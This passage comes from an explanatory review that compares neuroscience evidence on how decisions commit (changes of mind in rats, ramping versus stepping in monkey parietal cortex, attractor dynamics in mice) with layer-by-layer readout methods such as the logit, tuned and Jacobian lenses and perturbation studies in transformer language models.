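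This is direct evidence about commitment as defined earlier, where the class of changes is weak pulses of motion. But the shifts are averages over thousands of trials, and they would look the same whether each decision gradually became less sensitive or a growing share of decisions had already stopped responding.

### Predicting changes of mind without the neurons

Kaufman and Peixoto looked for changes of mind in the neural activity and then compared them with behaviour. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) started from behaviour instead. Their five rats did a version of the clicks task in which one speaker played 38 clicks per second on average and the other played 2, and the speakers swapped roles at random about once per second. The rat got water for choosing the side with the higher click rate at the end.

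Boyd-Meredith and colleagues fitted an accumulator to about 108,000 choices per rat, without neural data. The accumulator had no bound and was leaky, which makes sense when old clicks may no longer apply. They treated a change of sign in the accumulator as a predicted change of mind. They then looked at neurons in the frontal orienting fields, an area involved in preparing turns, and allowed 100 milliseconds for the neurons to respond.

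Firing rates reversed around the predicted times. The share of neurons that distinguished left from right was lowest exactly then, as expected if the provisional choice was passing through neutral. This low point came after the actual swaps between the speakers, so the neurons were following the accumulated evidence, which takes several clicks to reverse, and weren't simply responding to whichever side was currently louder.

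This is a strong check because the predicted times came from behaviour alone, but it has limits. The analysis covers the 103 of 579 active neurons whose firing differed between left and right choices. The accumulator has one fixed set of parameters per rat, so it can't represent changes in strategy or the influence of previous trials. The reversals are also averages over many events, so they don't show how abrupt any single one was.

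### Five jumps that make a ramp

Suppose the activity of a neuron jumps from 0 to 1 once per trial, at a different time on each of five trials.

| Time | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
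| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The average rises in a straight line, although the activity never takes an intermediate value on any trial. Five trials that each rose by 0.2 per step would give the same last column. The same thing can happen in a transformer when activity is averaged across prompts at each layer.

For years, neuroscientists had seen averages like this in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct the eyes. When a monkey judges the direction of moving dots and answers by looking at a target, the average firing of many LIP neurons ramps up or down, faster for stronger motion. Most researchers thought these ramps showed evidence accumulating. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) asked whether the ramps could instead come from averaging abrupt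 steps on single trials.

They fitted two models to the spikes of 40 neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a drift-diffusion process with only an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at a neutral level and jumps up or down once, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. The direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike counts did, although the model was fitted without the choices.

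### Why the model comparison didn't settle it

*Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* (Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues, 2016) defends accumulation, arguing that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its jump anywhere in the trial, while the ramping model always had to start its ramp at the same time. The trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion. It could also have started using the motion at different times on different trials, and a short ramp with a variable start looks much like a step.

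They also pointed to experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing slightly after every shape. If each neuron made only one jump per trial, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because more of the neurons would already have jumped, but the effect did not shrink. This seems the best argument against single steps, although it comes from a different task. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, replied that they had claimed only that single steps gave a better statistical description of the spikes for most of the neurons.

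Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, then found a fault in the ramping model. When the evidence went against a neuron's preferred side, the model's firing rate fell almost to zero, whereas real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second. To see how much this mattered, Zylberberg and Shadlen generated artificial spikes from the ramping model. The comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one of the simulated data sets. But when they added a constant 10 spikes per second, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, even though the spikes still came from a ramping process.

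*No cause for pause*, by Latimer, Huk and Pillow, added a baseline to the ramping model and found that the ramping and stepping models were each better for roughly half the neurons. Zoltowski (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, also got a roughly even split with an improved ramping model. However, that model fit many neurons only with a lot of noise, and a very noisy ramp can cross most of its range almost at once, which makes it hard to tell from a step. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* (2021), dopamine signals looked like ramps in about half the single trials and like steps in the other half. Luo and colleagues have since proposed an explanation for ramps and steps in rats that involves a change of neural mode.

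### Watching single decisions in parietal cortex

Latimer and colleagues said in 2015 that settling the question would require recording from several neurons simultaneously. This was hard to do in LIP. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that neurons there that respond to the same part of the visual field aren't grouped together, so older electrodes rarely recorded many of them at once. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new probes with hundreds of recording sites to record 54 to 203 neurons at a time in two monkeys.

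They combined the neurons' activity into a single number in several ways. One set of weights came from fitting a straight ramp to each trial, which could have created the result they were looking for. But the main direction of variation in the population gave similar traces, and so did a plain average of the neurons that responded to one of the targets. On single trials the traces wandered up and down and gradually spread apart, as a drift diffusion process would.

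Steinemann and colleagues also trained choice decoders on the even-numbered trials and tested them on the odd-numbered ones. A decoder trained only on activity 450 milliseconds after the motion began worked nearly as well at other times as decoders trained for those times. Another decoder was trained only to detect when the monkey was about to look left, using trials that all ended in a leftward look. It still predicted whether the monkey would look left or right almost as well as the choice decoders did. The same combination of neurons seems to carry both the choice and its timing.

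The signal also predicted behaviour among trials with the same motion. Higher values early in a trial predicted more leftward choices and faster ones. These early values added much less predictive power once Steinemann and colleagues controlled for a later value, as accumulation implies, because the later total already includes the earlier one. Random combinations of neurons barely predicted choice or speed.

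Some of this evidence could also fit a signal that jumps instead of diffusing. Steinemann and colleagues show that the variance of the signal grows over time, and that its values at different times correlate as they would in diffusion. But a signal could instead stay at 0 until a random moment within one second, then jump to +1 or −1 with equal probability. After half a second, the signal has jumped in half the trials and the variance is 0.5; after a full second, it has jumped in all of them and the variance is 1. A diffusing signal can have the same variance at every moment and the same correlation between any two moments. Latimer, Huk and Pillow likewise found that an analysis based on covariance didn't reliably distinguish ramps from steps in their data.

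The wandering traces and the experiments with shapes make gradual accumulation the more likely account of the LIP population's activity, but individual neurons may not change gradually. Latimer and colleagues noted that a population could ramp within a single trial if its neurons each stepped at different times.

### A choice or a movement?

In the monkey experiments above, choosing left always meant moving the hand or the eyes to the left. A decoder trained on such trials can't distinguish a judgement about the dots from a plan to move. *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* (2024) separates the two with a decision variable that has one dimension for the perceptual judgement and another for the movement. Prefrontal activity first reflected the judgement, to a degree that depended on the evidence. It reflected the movement only later, along a perpendicular direction,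 so a decoder trained on the movement alone would have detected the choice too late.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, raise the same concern about LIP. They trained monkeys to look at a neutral target as soon as they had decided, and to show which direction they had chosen only afterwards. In this task, LIP had distinct but coordinated representations for the two reports. The single decision variable that Steinemann and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on using a task in which one eye movement reports both that the monkey has decided and what it chose.

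## What do layer-by-layer readouts show about a transformer's answer?

Researchers can apply a transformer's final output step to its state after any earlier layer to see which answer scores highest at that point. This step serves as a built-in choice decoder, whereas neuroscientists have to train one for each animal.

### The logit lens

This method is called the *logit lens*, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who described it in 2020. For the state h_l after layer l, it computes

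logits at layer l = W_U Norm(h_l),

where Norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is its output matrix. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve for each candidate answer. In a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B", for example, the token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer. A high rank along the way isn't final, because later layers can overwrite it, according to *PatchLens*.

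The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the directions that W_U reads, but training requires this only of the last layer. Suppose a model reads a list of clicks and has to answer "right" or "left". W_U reads the model's preference between the two answers from one direction in state space, x, and ignores another, y. Layer 10 writes the result of the count into y, and layer 20 copies it into x.

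| After layer | x | y | Logit lens | Probe trained on that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no preference | no preference |
| 10 | 0 | +2 | no preference | right |
| 15 | 0 | +2 | no preference | right |
| 20 | +2 | +2 | right | right |

The logit lens shows a sudden decision at layer 20, although the model worked out the answer at layer 10.

Real models have similar gaps. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 5–8% with the plain logit lens and 30–36% with a learned correction.

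### Correcting for each layer

The *tuned lens*, which the 2023 paper introduced, adds such a correction:

logits at layer l = W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l).

Each layer has its own matrix A_l and offset b_l. Training adjusts them to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the click example, the matrix for layer 10 would add y to x, and the lens would show the answer ten layers earlier.

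But this training rewards any way of predicting the final output, including ways that don't reflect what the model has computed by that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every prompt. An early reading can therefore match the final output without using anything in the state.

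Gurnee and colleagues propose the *Jacobian lens* instead. They measure how a small change in the state at layer l would change the final state, at the same token position and at later ones. Averaging these derivatives over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J_l, and the lens computes

softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l)).

The Jacobian lens gives the highest scores to words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. On one prompt that required identifying Mars before answering "red", it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" through successive layers. The tuned lens already showed "red" when the Jacobian lens still showed "color". Deleting the Jacobian lens's directions for intermediate words like "Mars" changed the output about twice as much as deleting the directions found by the other two lenses, which suggests that the Jacobian lens comes closer to what the model uses. However, it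 was worse than both at predicting the next token through most of the network, and its readings in the first third of the layers were mostly noise.

Researchers still use all three lenses, and the right one depends on the question. The Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate steps, while the logit lens is adequate near the output, where all three agree. In earlier layers, a claim about when an answer appears needs support from more than one readout. The text used to fit a lens also affects its readout. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens to Ministral-3-8B on English text and another on Chinese text. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens from identical states on every prompt. Lenses refitted on the same language gave different top tokens on at most 10% of prompts.

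A lens can also miss an answer at every layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens found the answer at some layer in 61 of them, and the tuned lens found it in one more. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five others, and no decoder worked on the remaining five.

### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to look for the layer where a model commits to an answer. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 random questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, QASC tests combining facts, MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions. Every question had four options, and the prompt ended just before the answer letter, so the model had to choose in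 a single forward pass.

At each layer, they ranked the letters A to D by their logits at the last token. They then looked up the rank of the letter that the model finally chose and averaged this over the 100 questions. If r(l) is the average rank after layer l, the Hard Decision Layer is the layer where r(l−1) − r(l) is largest. (The published formula has the sign reversed, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

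| Model | Layers | Hard Decision Layer | CommonsenseQA accuracy before | After | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 on all four datasets | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18; 23 on SuperGPQA | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32; 33 on SuperGPQA | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 on all four datasets | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Qwen3-4B goes from an accuracy of 0.25, the level expected from guessing, to its final accuracy, while the other three models improve further in later layers. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether "before" and "after" refer to two neighbouring layers or to averages over all the layers on each side, so the size of the one-layer jump is uncertain.

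Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama for one pass over 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset. The Hard Decision Layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases, and they call it invariant. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from layer 23 to layer 18. The original 23 may have been the anomaly, because Llama's final accuracy on those questions was only 0.32 before fine-tuning, and with 100 hard questions the steepest step could easily end up at the wrong layer. Using three or five options instead of four did not change the layer in either model.

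The labels changed the size of the jump but not where it occurred. With the letters A to D, Qwen's accuracy on QASC was 0.70 after layer 25 and 0.72 at the end. Ordinary numerals gave nearly the same result. With the Roman numerals i to iv, accuracy was 0.57 after layer 25 and rose to 0.77 by the end.

### What an average rank can hide

Every improving curve has a steepest step, so a model would have a Hard Decision Layer by this definition even if it settled different questions at very different depths. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the chosen option jumps from third place to first on 20 at layer 25 and on 8 at each of ten other layers. The average rank improves by 0.40 at layer 25 and by 0.16 at each of the others. Layer 25 counts as the Hard Decision Layer, although it settled only a fifth of the questions. The same averaging problem misled neuroscientists about ramps and steps.

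For Qwen3-4B, the published averages partly rule this out. On CommonsenseQA, the letter the model finally chose had an average rank of 2.42 just before layer 25 and 1.01 at that layer. Because ranks are whole numbers, an average of 1.01 over 100 questions means that the logit lens already ranked the chosen letter first on 99 of them. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average rank at layer 18 was still 1.97. That is possible only if another letter was ahead on at least 33 of the 100 questions, so layer 18 doesn't settle Llama's answer to every question.

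Ranks also don't show how strongly the model favours an option. If the logits for A to D are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, adding 0.4 to A moves it from last to first, which can look like a decision even though the change is small. Adding another 5 to A is a much larger change, but it leaves A's rank the same.

Researchers could avoid both problems by plotting, for each question separately, the chosen letter's logit minus the highest of the other three at each layer. They could then record the layer after which this margin stays positive. If a model had one decision layer, the margin would rise suddenly there and stay positive afterward for most questions. With gradual refinement, the margin would rise smoothly and cross zero at many different layers, depending on the question.

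*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) examined individual questions with a different readout. Each layer's attention component has 28 *heads* that work in parallel, and the readout was the number of heads that favoured each option. At the first layer, all 28 favoured A. Near the middle, up to 25 favoured "I don't know", whether or not the final answer was correct. On a question the model answered correctly, the right option took the lead about 68% of the way through the layers and had 22 heads by 82%. On a question the model got wrong, no option had more than about half the heads after 65% of the depth. The heads settled on an answer over several layers on the first question and never settled on the second, which we wouldn't expect if a single layer determined the answer.

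### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. The logit lens, applied to the letters A to D, can detect only the result of the second step. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used trained probes to separate the two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

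They trained the probes on easy science questions to identify the correct option. One set read the model's state at the line break after the last option, and another read it at the tokens of "Answer: (", just before the model responds. They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so that the third option might now be labelled A, and tested the probes without retraining them. The line-break probes still identified the correct option's position in the middle layers, but not its new letter. In late layers, the probes at "Answer: (" identified the new letter but not the position.

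This suggests that the model selects an option while it is still reading the prompt and looks up the letter later. The selection also happens at an earlier token position, which the Hard Decision Layer study didn't examine. The apparent decision at layer 25 could be attention moving a finished choice to the last token. However, a probe trained to find the correct option may detect that the option is correct even if the model hasn't chosen it. Wong and colleagues also patched states along the probes' directions and report that the results support the same two steps.

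The letter's identity reaches the last token a few layers before it shows up in the output scores. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gave Olmo 7B Instruct pairs of prompts that asked the same question with the options in a different order, then patched the last token's state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Patching before layer 22 did not change the predicted letter, and layer 24 was decisive. The logit lens showed the largest increases in the chosen letter's score at layers 26 and 29, so a readout based on those scores would have dated the answer at least two layers too late.

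Unusual labels show the translation step more directly. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the states of some models at first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. The result with Roman numerals in Qwen3-4B fits this pattern. The correct label ranked first less often after layer 25, even though the questions and options were the same as before and final accuracy was slightly higher. The new labels seem more likely to have slowed the conversion of a choice into a label than to have affected how the model chose.

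A small test on maths problems also gives some evidence against a layer devoted to choosing options. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal let Qwen3-4B write out solutions and applied the logit lens as it produced the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens. The top token again tended to stabilize around layer 25, though less clearly. They suggest from this that the Hard Decision Layer may extend to ordinary text. The result could equally mean that layer 25 is roughly where Qwen's next token becomes readable in the output directions, whatever the task.

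The logit lens sometimes misses an answer that a model's states contain. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studied models that count items in a text. A linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly from states averaged over the items, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is perfect). The logit lens was right at most 23% of the time on the same averaged states, and 42% at the last token. The model's own answers were right 39% of the time. The directions that encoded the count were almost perpendicular to those the output matrix uses, so the models often wrote the wrong number even though their states contained the right one.

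The order resembles the one in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, where the judgement appeared before the movement. Gurnee and colleagues call the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "motor" layers for a similar reason. In these layers, the Jacobian lens shows mainly the next token, whereas in earlier layers it often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

### Guesses, refinement and phases

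Other studies describe a longer process. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models and concluded that early layers produce rough predictions that later layers refine. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English text, such as "the" and punctuation, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions.

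An early tuned lens may depend mostly on its fixed offset. The best prediction from a state with no useful information is a common word, so the guesses could come from the lens instead of the model. To test this, Gupta and colleagues compared the lens with the model's final layer and found that both gave frequent tokens about the same probability. They also trained a lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated the early layers. Neither test removes the offset, so it remains unclear how much of the guessing comes from the model.

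Gupta and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions are more secure. The valid labels rose to the top of the whole vocabulary within roughly the first half of the layers, and the ranking among them kept changing after that. To check this without a lens, they took the state from a prompt that called for "positive" or "negative" and inserted it into a run that called for a letter from A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the state in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later ones. The kind of answer was therefore fixed by the middle layers. The Hard Decision Layer study can't detect this stage because it ranks only the four letters against one another.

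The layer at which an answer appears also varies with the word, so no single layer marks the decision for every token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words like "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When a fact took three tokens to write, the first token appeared around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

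Lombardo and colleagues studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and divided the process into three phases. They trained tuned lenses and measured how similar the most strongly corrected directions were in neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, levelled off and then fell, and they placed the phase boundaries at the two points where the trend changed. The table shows how often each lens ranked the model's final token first.

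| Phase | Average share of layers | Trained lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates appear | 20% | from 20% to 35% | about 1% |
| One candidate gains on the others | 59% | up to about 56% | 3–10% |
| The winner moves into the output directions | 21% | continues to rise | 30–50% |

A single constant guess couldn't be right 20% of the time, so the trained lens must be using the state even in the first phase. It may be using little more than the current word, since some words make the next one easy to guess. The middle phase gets longer in deeper models, while the other two take up a nearly constant number of layers.

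The three-way division is partly a result of the method, which always finds one bend in each half of the curve. The trained lens improved continuously across both boundaries. The contrast between the lenses is more informative. When the logit lens's curve begins to rise steeply, the trained lens already ranks the final token first in about half of all cases. The same forward passes can therefore show a sharp late jump or a gradual early rise, depending on the lens. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational.

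They are also averages over many tokens, so a smooth rise could conceal abrupt changes in individual runs. Gurnee and colleagues found such changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state at that word moved smoothly between the two countries as the mixture changed. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. On individual prompts, even equal mixtures ended up near one of the two. Because the measurement compared each state with those for the two unmixed countries, the sharpness can't come from translation into output directions. However, the experiment tested how the model interprets a word it has read, which is not the same as choosing an answer.

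## Does a trajectory that settles show an attractor?

The state of a rat's neural population can stop moving because it has reached an attractor, or because the clicks driving it have stopped. Recordings of undisturbed trials often aren't enough to tell which happened, because an attractor differs from other resting points only in that the state returns to it after being pushed away.

### Wells and lines

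Suppose a decision variable x changes in silence according to

dx/dt = x − x³.

The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and +1, so these are the fixed points. We can picture x as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the *potential*, V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. The ball's velocity is the downhill slope. The landscape has two valleys, or wells, with a hill between them at 0. The bottoms of the wells, at −1 (left) and +1 (right), are *point attractors*. The hilltop is not an attractor, because the smallest push sends the ball away from it. It separates the two basins of attraction, so x moves to +1 from any positive value and to −1 from any negative value.

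Suppose x has settled at +1, and an experimenter pushes it left by 0.6 on one trial and by 1.2 on another. Euler's method, in steps of 0.5, gives these values.

| Step | After a push to 0.4 | After a push to −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 0.92 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 0.99 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The first push leaves the state in the right-hand basin, and it recovers. The second carries it over the hill, and the choice changes.

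Steady evidence for the right-hand choice adds an input u to the rule, giving dx/dt = x − x³ + u, and tilts the landscape to the right. Once u exceeds about 0.385, the left well disappears, and a state that had settled there moves to the right well. An attractor therefore protects a choice against weak or brief evidence, but strong, lasting evidence can overturn it.

The clicks accumulator with λ = 0 has no wells, because every value is a fixed point. If states near this line of fixed points also return to it, it is a *line attractor*. The simplest example has two coordinates:

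dx/dt = u, dy/dt = −y.

The effect of a push fades in the y direction but lasts in the x direction. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares such a system to a ball on flat ground, and the double well to a ball that falls into one of two valleys.

If a double well and a line attractor both rest at x = +1, their undisturbed recordings look the same. After a push to 0.4, the double well goes back to +1 and the line attractor stays at 0.4. But a return to +1 doesn't show that the system can hold that state on its own. A variable that follows dx/dt = u − x, with a steady outside input of u = 1, also goes back to +1 from any starting point, but it falls to 0 when the input ends.

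### How networks produce attractors

In 2002, Wang showed how a network of spiking neurons could produce two wells. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network works. Two pools of excitatory neurons receive the evidence for left and for right, and a pool of inhibitory neurons makes them compete. A small lead for one pool grows until that pool fires strongly and the other is suppressed. In 2006, Wong and Wang reduced the network to two variables, one for each pool's activity. In the plane of these variables, each choice has its own attractor. Between the attractors lies a *saddle point*, which states approach along one direction and leave along another. The states that converge on the saddle form the border between the two basins, so the saddle corresponds to the hilltop between the wells.

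In 2013, Mante and colleagues used line attractors to explain how a network can follow one kind of evidence and ignore another. Monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. The researchers trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on the same task. Both kinds of evidence pushed the network's state off a line attractor. The state then returned to the line, at a new place if the evidence was relevant and at its old place if it was irrelevant.

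A small change to the line attractor above shows how this can happen. If dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −y, then x + y stays constant when there is no input. A push of (0, 1) is perpendicular to the line, yet x rises by 1 as y decays to 0. A push of (−1, 1) is larger but has no lasting effect, because it adds nothing to x + y. The immediate size of a disturbance is therefore a poor guide to its lasting effect. A cue that changes which sum the dynamics preserve also changes which evidence affects where the state settles.

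Nobody can draw the landscape of a network with hundreds of units. Sussillo and Barak published what became the standard method for such networks in 2013. A computer takes many states that the network visits and adjusts each one to minimize ½‖F(x)‖², which depends only on the speed of movement there. Where it reaches zero, there is a fixed point; where it comes close, there is a slow point at which the state lingers. Near a fixed point, a small disturbance δ changes approximately as

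dδ/dt = Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian of F at that point. Its eigenvalues give the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink along particular directions. Negative ones mean shrinking, positive ones mean growth, and zero means that the disturbance persists. In the double well, J is the single number 1 − 3x², which is −2 at the two attractors and +1 at the hilltop. The first line attractor above has eigenvalues of 0 and −1.

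The method requires knowing F. Researchers know F for an artificial network, but for a brain they first have to fit a model. Genkin and colleagues add that linearizing describes the dynamics only close to each fixed point. In a transformer, F also changes from layer to layer.

### Pushing the state in a living brain

In an experiment published in 2019, Inagaki and colleagues had mice remember through a delay whether to lick left or right. During the delay, activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area that prepares licking, moved toward one of two end points, one for each direction. The researchers then briefly disturbed this activity with light. It usually returned toward the end point it had been approaching, but occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. These two outcomes are the two columns of the table above. With a line attractor,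 the activity would have stayed wherever the disturbance put it.

The switches are the most persuasive part, because the animal's behaviour changed with the activity. The experiment also tested whether single cells hold the memory by themselves, for example by responding slowly to their inputs. Recordings from inside neurons showed no such slowing during the delay, according to the Simons Foundation.

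The origin of the wells is less clear. In their review of movement control, *Embodied sensorimotor control*, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) read the results as evidence for a discrete attractor driven by input from outside the area. They also cite evidence that the cerebellum shapes the attractors in this area. The two end points may therefore belong to a larger circuit that includes the recorded neurons.

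A state pushed away from an attractor can also move further away before it returns. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fits network models to activity in the same area. In these models, inputs first grow along certain directions, and the trajectories later collapse onto two choice attractors. A researcher who measured the state too soon after a push would see it moving further away and might wrongly conclude that there was no attractor.

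Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested a line attractor directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They studied neurons in the hypothalamus whose activity tracks how aggressive a mouse is. A mouse can't fight while its head is held under a microscope, but many of the same neurons respond when it watches other mice fight. In a model of the activity during watching, activity lingered along one direction and quickly faded along a perpendicular one.

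Vinograd and colleagues then removed the other mice and used light to activate five neurons that contributed most to the slow direction. They gave two-second pulses, 20 seconds apart. Each pulse moved the state further along the line. Between pulses it slid partway back but stayed above its starting level, and the gains levelled off after the third pulse. When they activated five neurons from the fast direction instead, the state left the line and returned before the next pulse.

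The experimenters also moved the state along the line and then pushed it off. It returned to its new position on the line, whereas a single well would have pulled it back to the old baseline. The fighting mice were gone, so what the animal saw can't explain the return. Neurons outside the targeted group also accumulated the pulses, which suggests that connections within the network were involved. The state slowly slid backward, so the line is only approximate.

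### Inferring a barrier from spikes

Genkin and colleagues looked for wells without disturbing the neurons. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and touched a target when ready. The researchers modelled activity in the dorsal premotor cortex as a single decision variable x that follows

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t).

Φ is the potential, ξ(t) is random noise, and D sets its size. Each neuron has its own curve that turns x into a firing rate. The potential and the curves could take any smooth shape, so the method wasn't limited to a few ready-made models.

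The fit converged for 117 of 128 neurons in one monkey and 67 of 88 in the other. In almost all of these fits, the state started near the top of a slope that led down to the correct choice, and a single barrier separated it from the wrong one. Errors occurred when noise carried the state over the barrier. Easy checkerboards gave a steeper slope and a higher barrier. Models fitted to whole groups of neurons predicted the monkeys' choices with median accuracies of 90% and 73%, although the fitting didn't use the choices.

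Genkin and colleagues simulated Wang's network to find out what kind of circuit could produce such a potential. They applied the same method to the network's spikes and again found a single barrier. They also suggest that the dispute over ramps and steps arose partly because earlier models made every neuron's firing rate rise or fall steadily with the decision variable.

This is good evidence that one variable with a barrier describes the population, but weaker evidence that the wells would exist without a stimulus. The checkerboard stayed on the screen and the potential Φ changed with its difficulty, so Φ combines the autonomous dynamics with the effect of a steady input. Inagaki's mice had to hold their choice after the instruction ended, so that experiment is a better test of whether the autonomous dynamics can maintain a choice.

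### Displacing Llama's state

Fernando and Guitchounts tried a similar push on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the first two principal components of its residual stream, the two directions along which it varies most across passages and layers. They laid out a grid in the plane of these directions, typically ten points by ten. They then ran one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", replaced the last token's state at a chosen layer with a grid point, and let the model continue.

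The state returned fairly close to its usual path in the plane after displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23. The paths varied widely and often ended far away after displacements at layer 0, and the failure to return was more drastic at layer 31. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model has stable channels that may correct errors, and call the behaviour "akin to a pseudo-attractor".

We can learn little from the failure at layer 31, because the model has almost no layers left in which to recover. The recoveries have at least two explanations besides an attractor. First, the displacement changed only the last token, so attention may have rebuilt that token's state from the earlier tokens, much as the outside input held the variable above at +1.

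The second is the growth of the residual stream. Suppose the undisturbed state has length 10, the disturbance has length 5 and is perpendicular to it, and later layers add the same vectors in both runs until the undisturbed state has length 100. The disturbance is still 5 units long, but it has gone from half the state's length to a twentieth, and the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states has shrunk from 27 degrees to 3. On a plot large enough to show the whole trajectory, this looks like recovery, even though no layer has reduced the disturbance.

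Growth might also explain the poor result at layer 0, where the state is shortest and the same displacement is proportionally largest. If attention alone rebuilt the state, it should have recovered best from the earliest displacements, because the most layers remained after them. That argument isn't decisive, since the earliest state also holds the identity of the last token, which the earlier tokens don't contain.

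Replacing a state with a grid point on the plane also deletes most of what distinguishes the prompt, because the point has only two coordinates and the replacement sets the state's position in all other directions to the average over passages and layers. The trajectories of different texts follow a common path, so a state can return to that path without recovering the information specific to its prompt. Two click prompts with opposite answers could appear to recover equally well even if the model gave the same answer to both. Fernando and Guitchounts note that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and they propose swapping in states from other inputs.

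A closer counterpart to the mouse experiment would use two prompts that differ only in their answer. The experimenter would move the model's state part of the way from one prompt's state to the other's, compare directions as well as distances, and check which answer the model gives.

### Do prompts on the same topic share an attractor?

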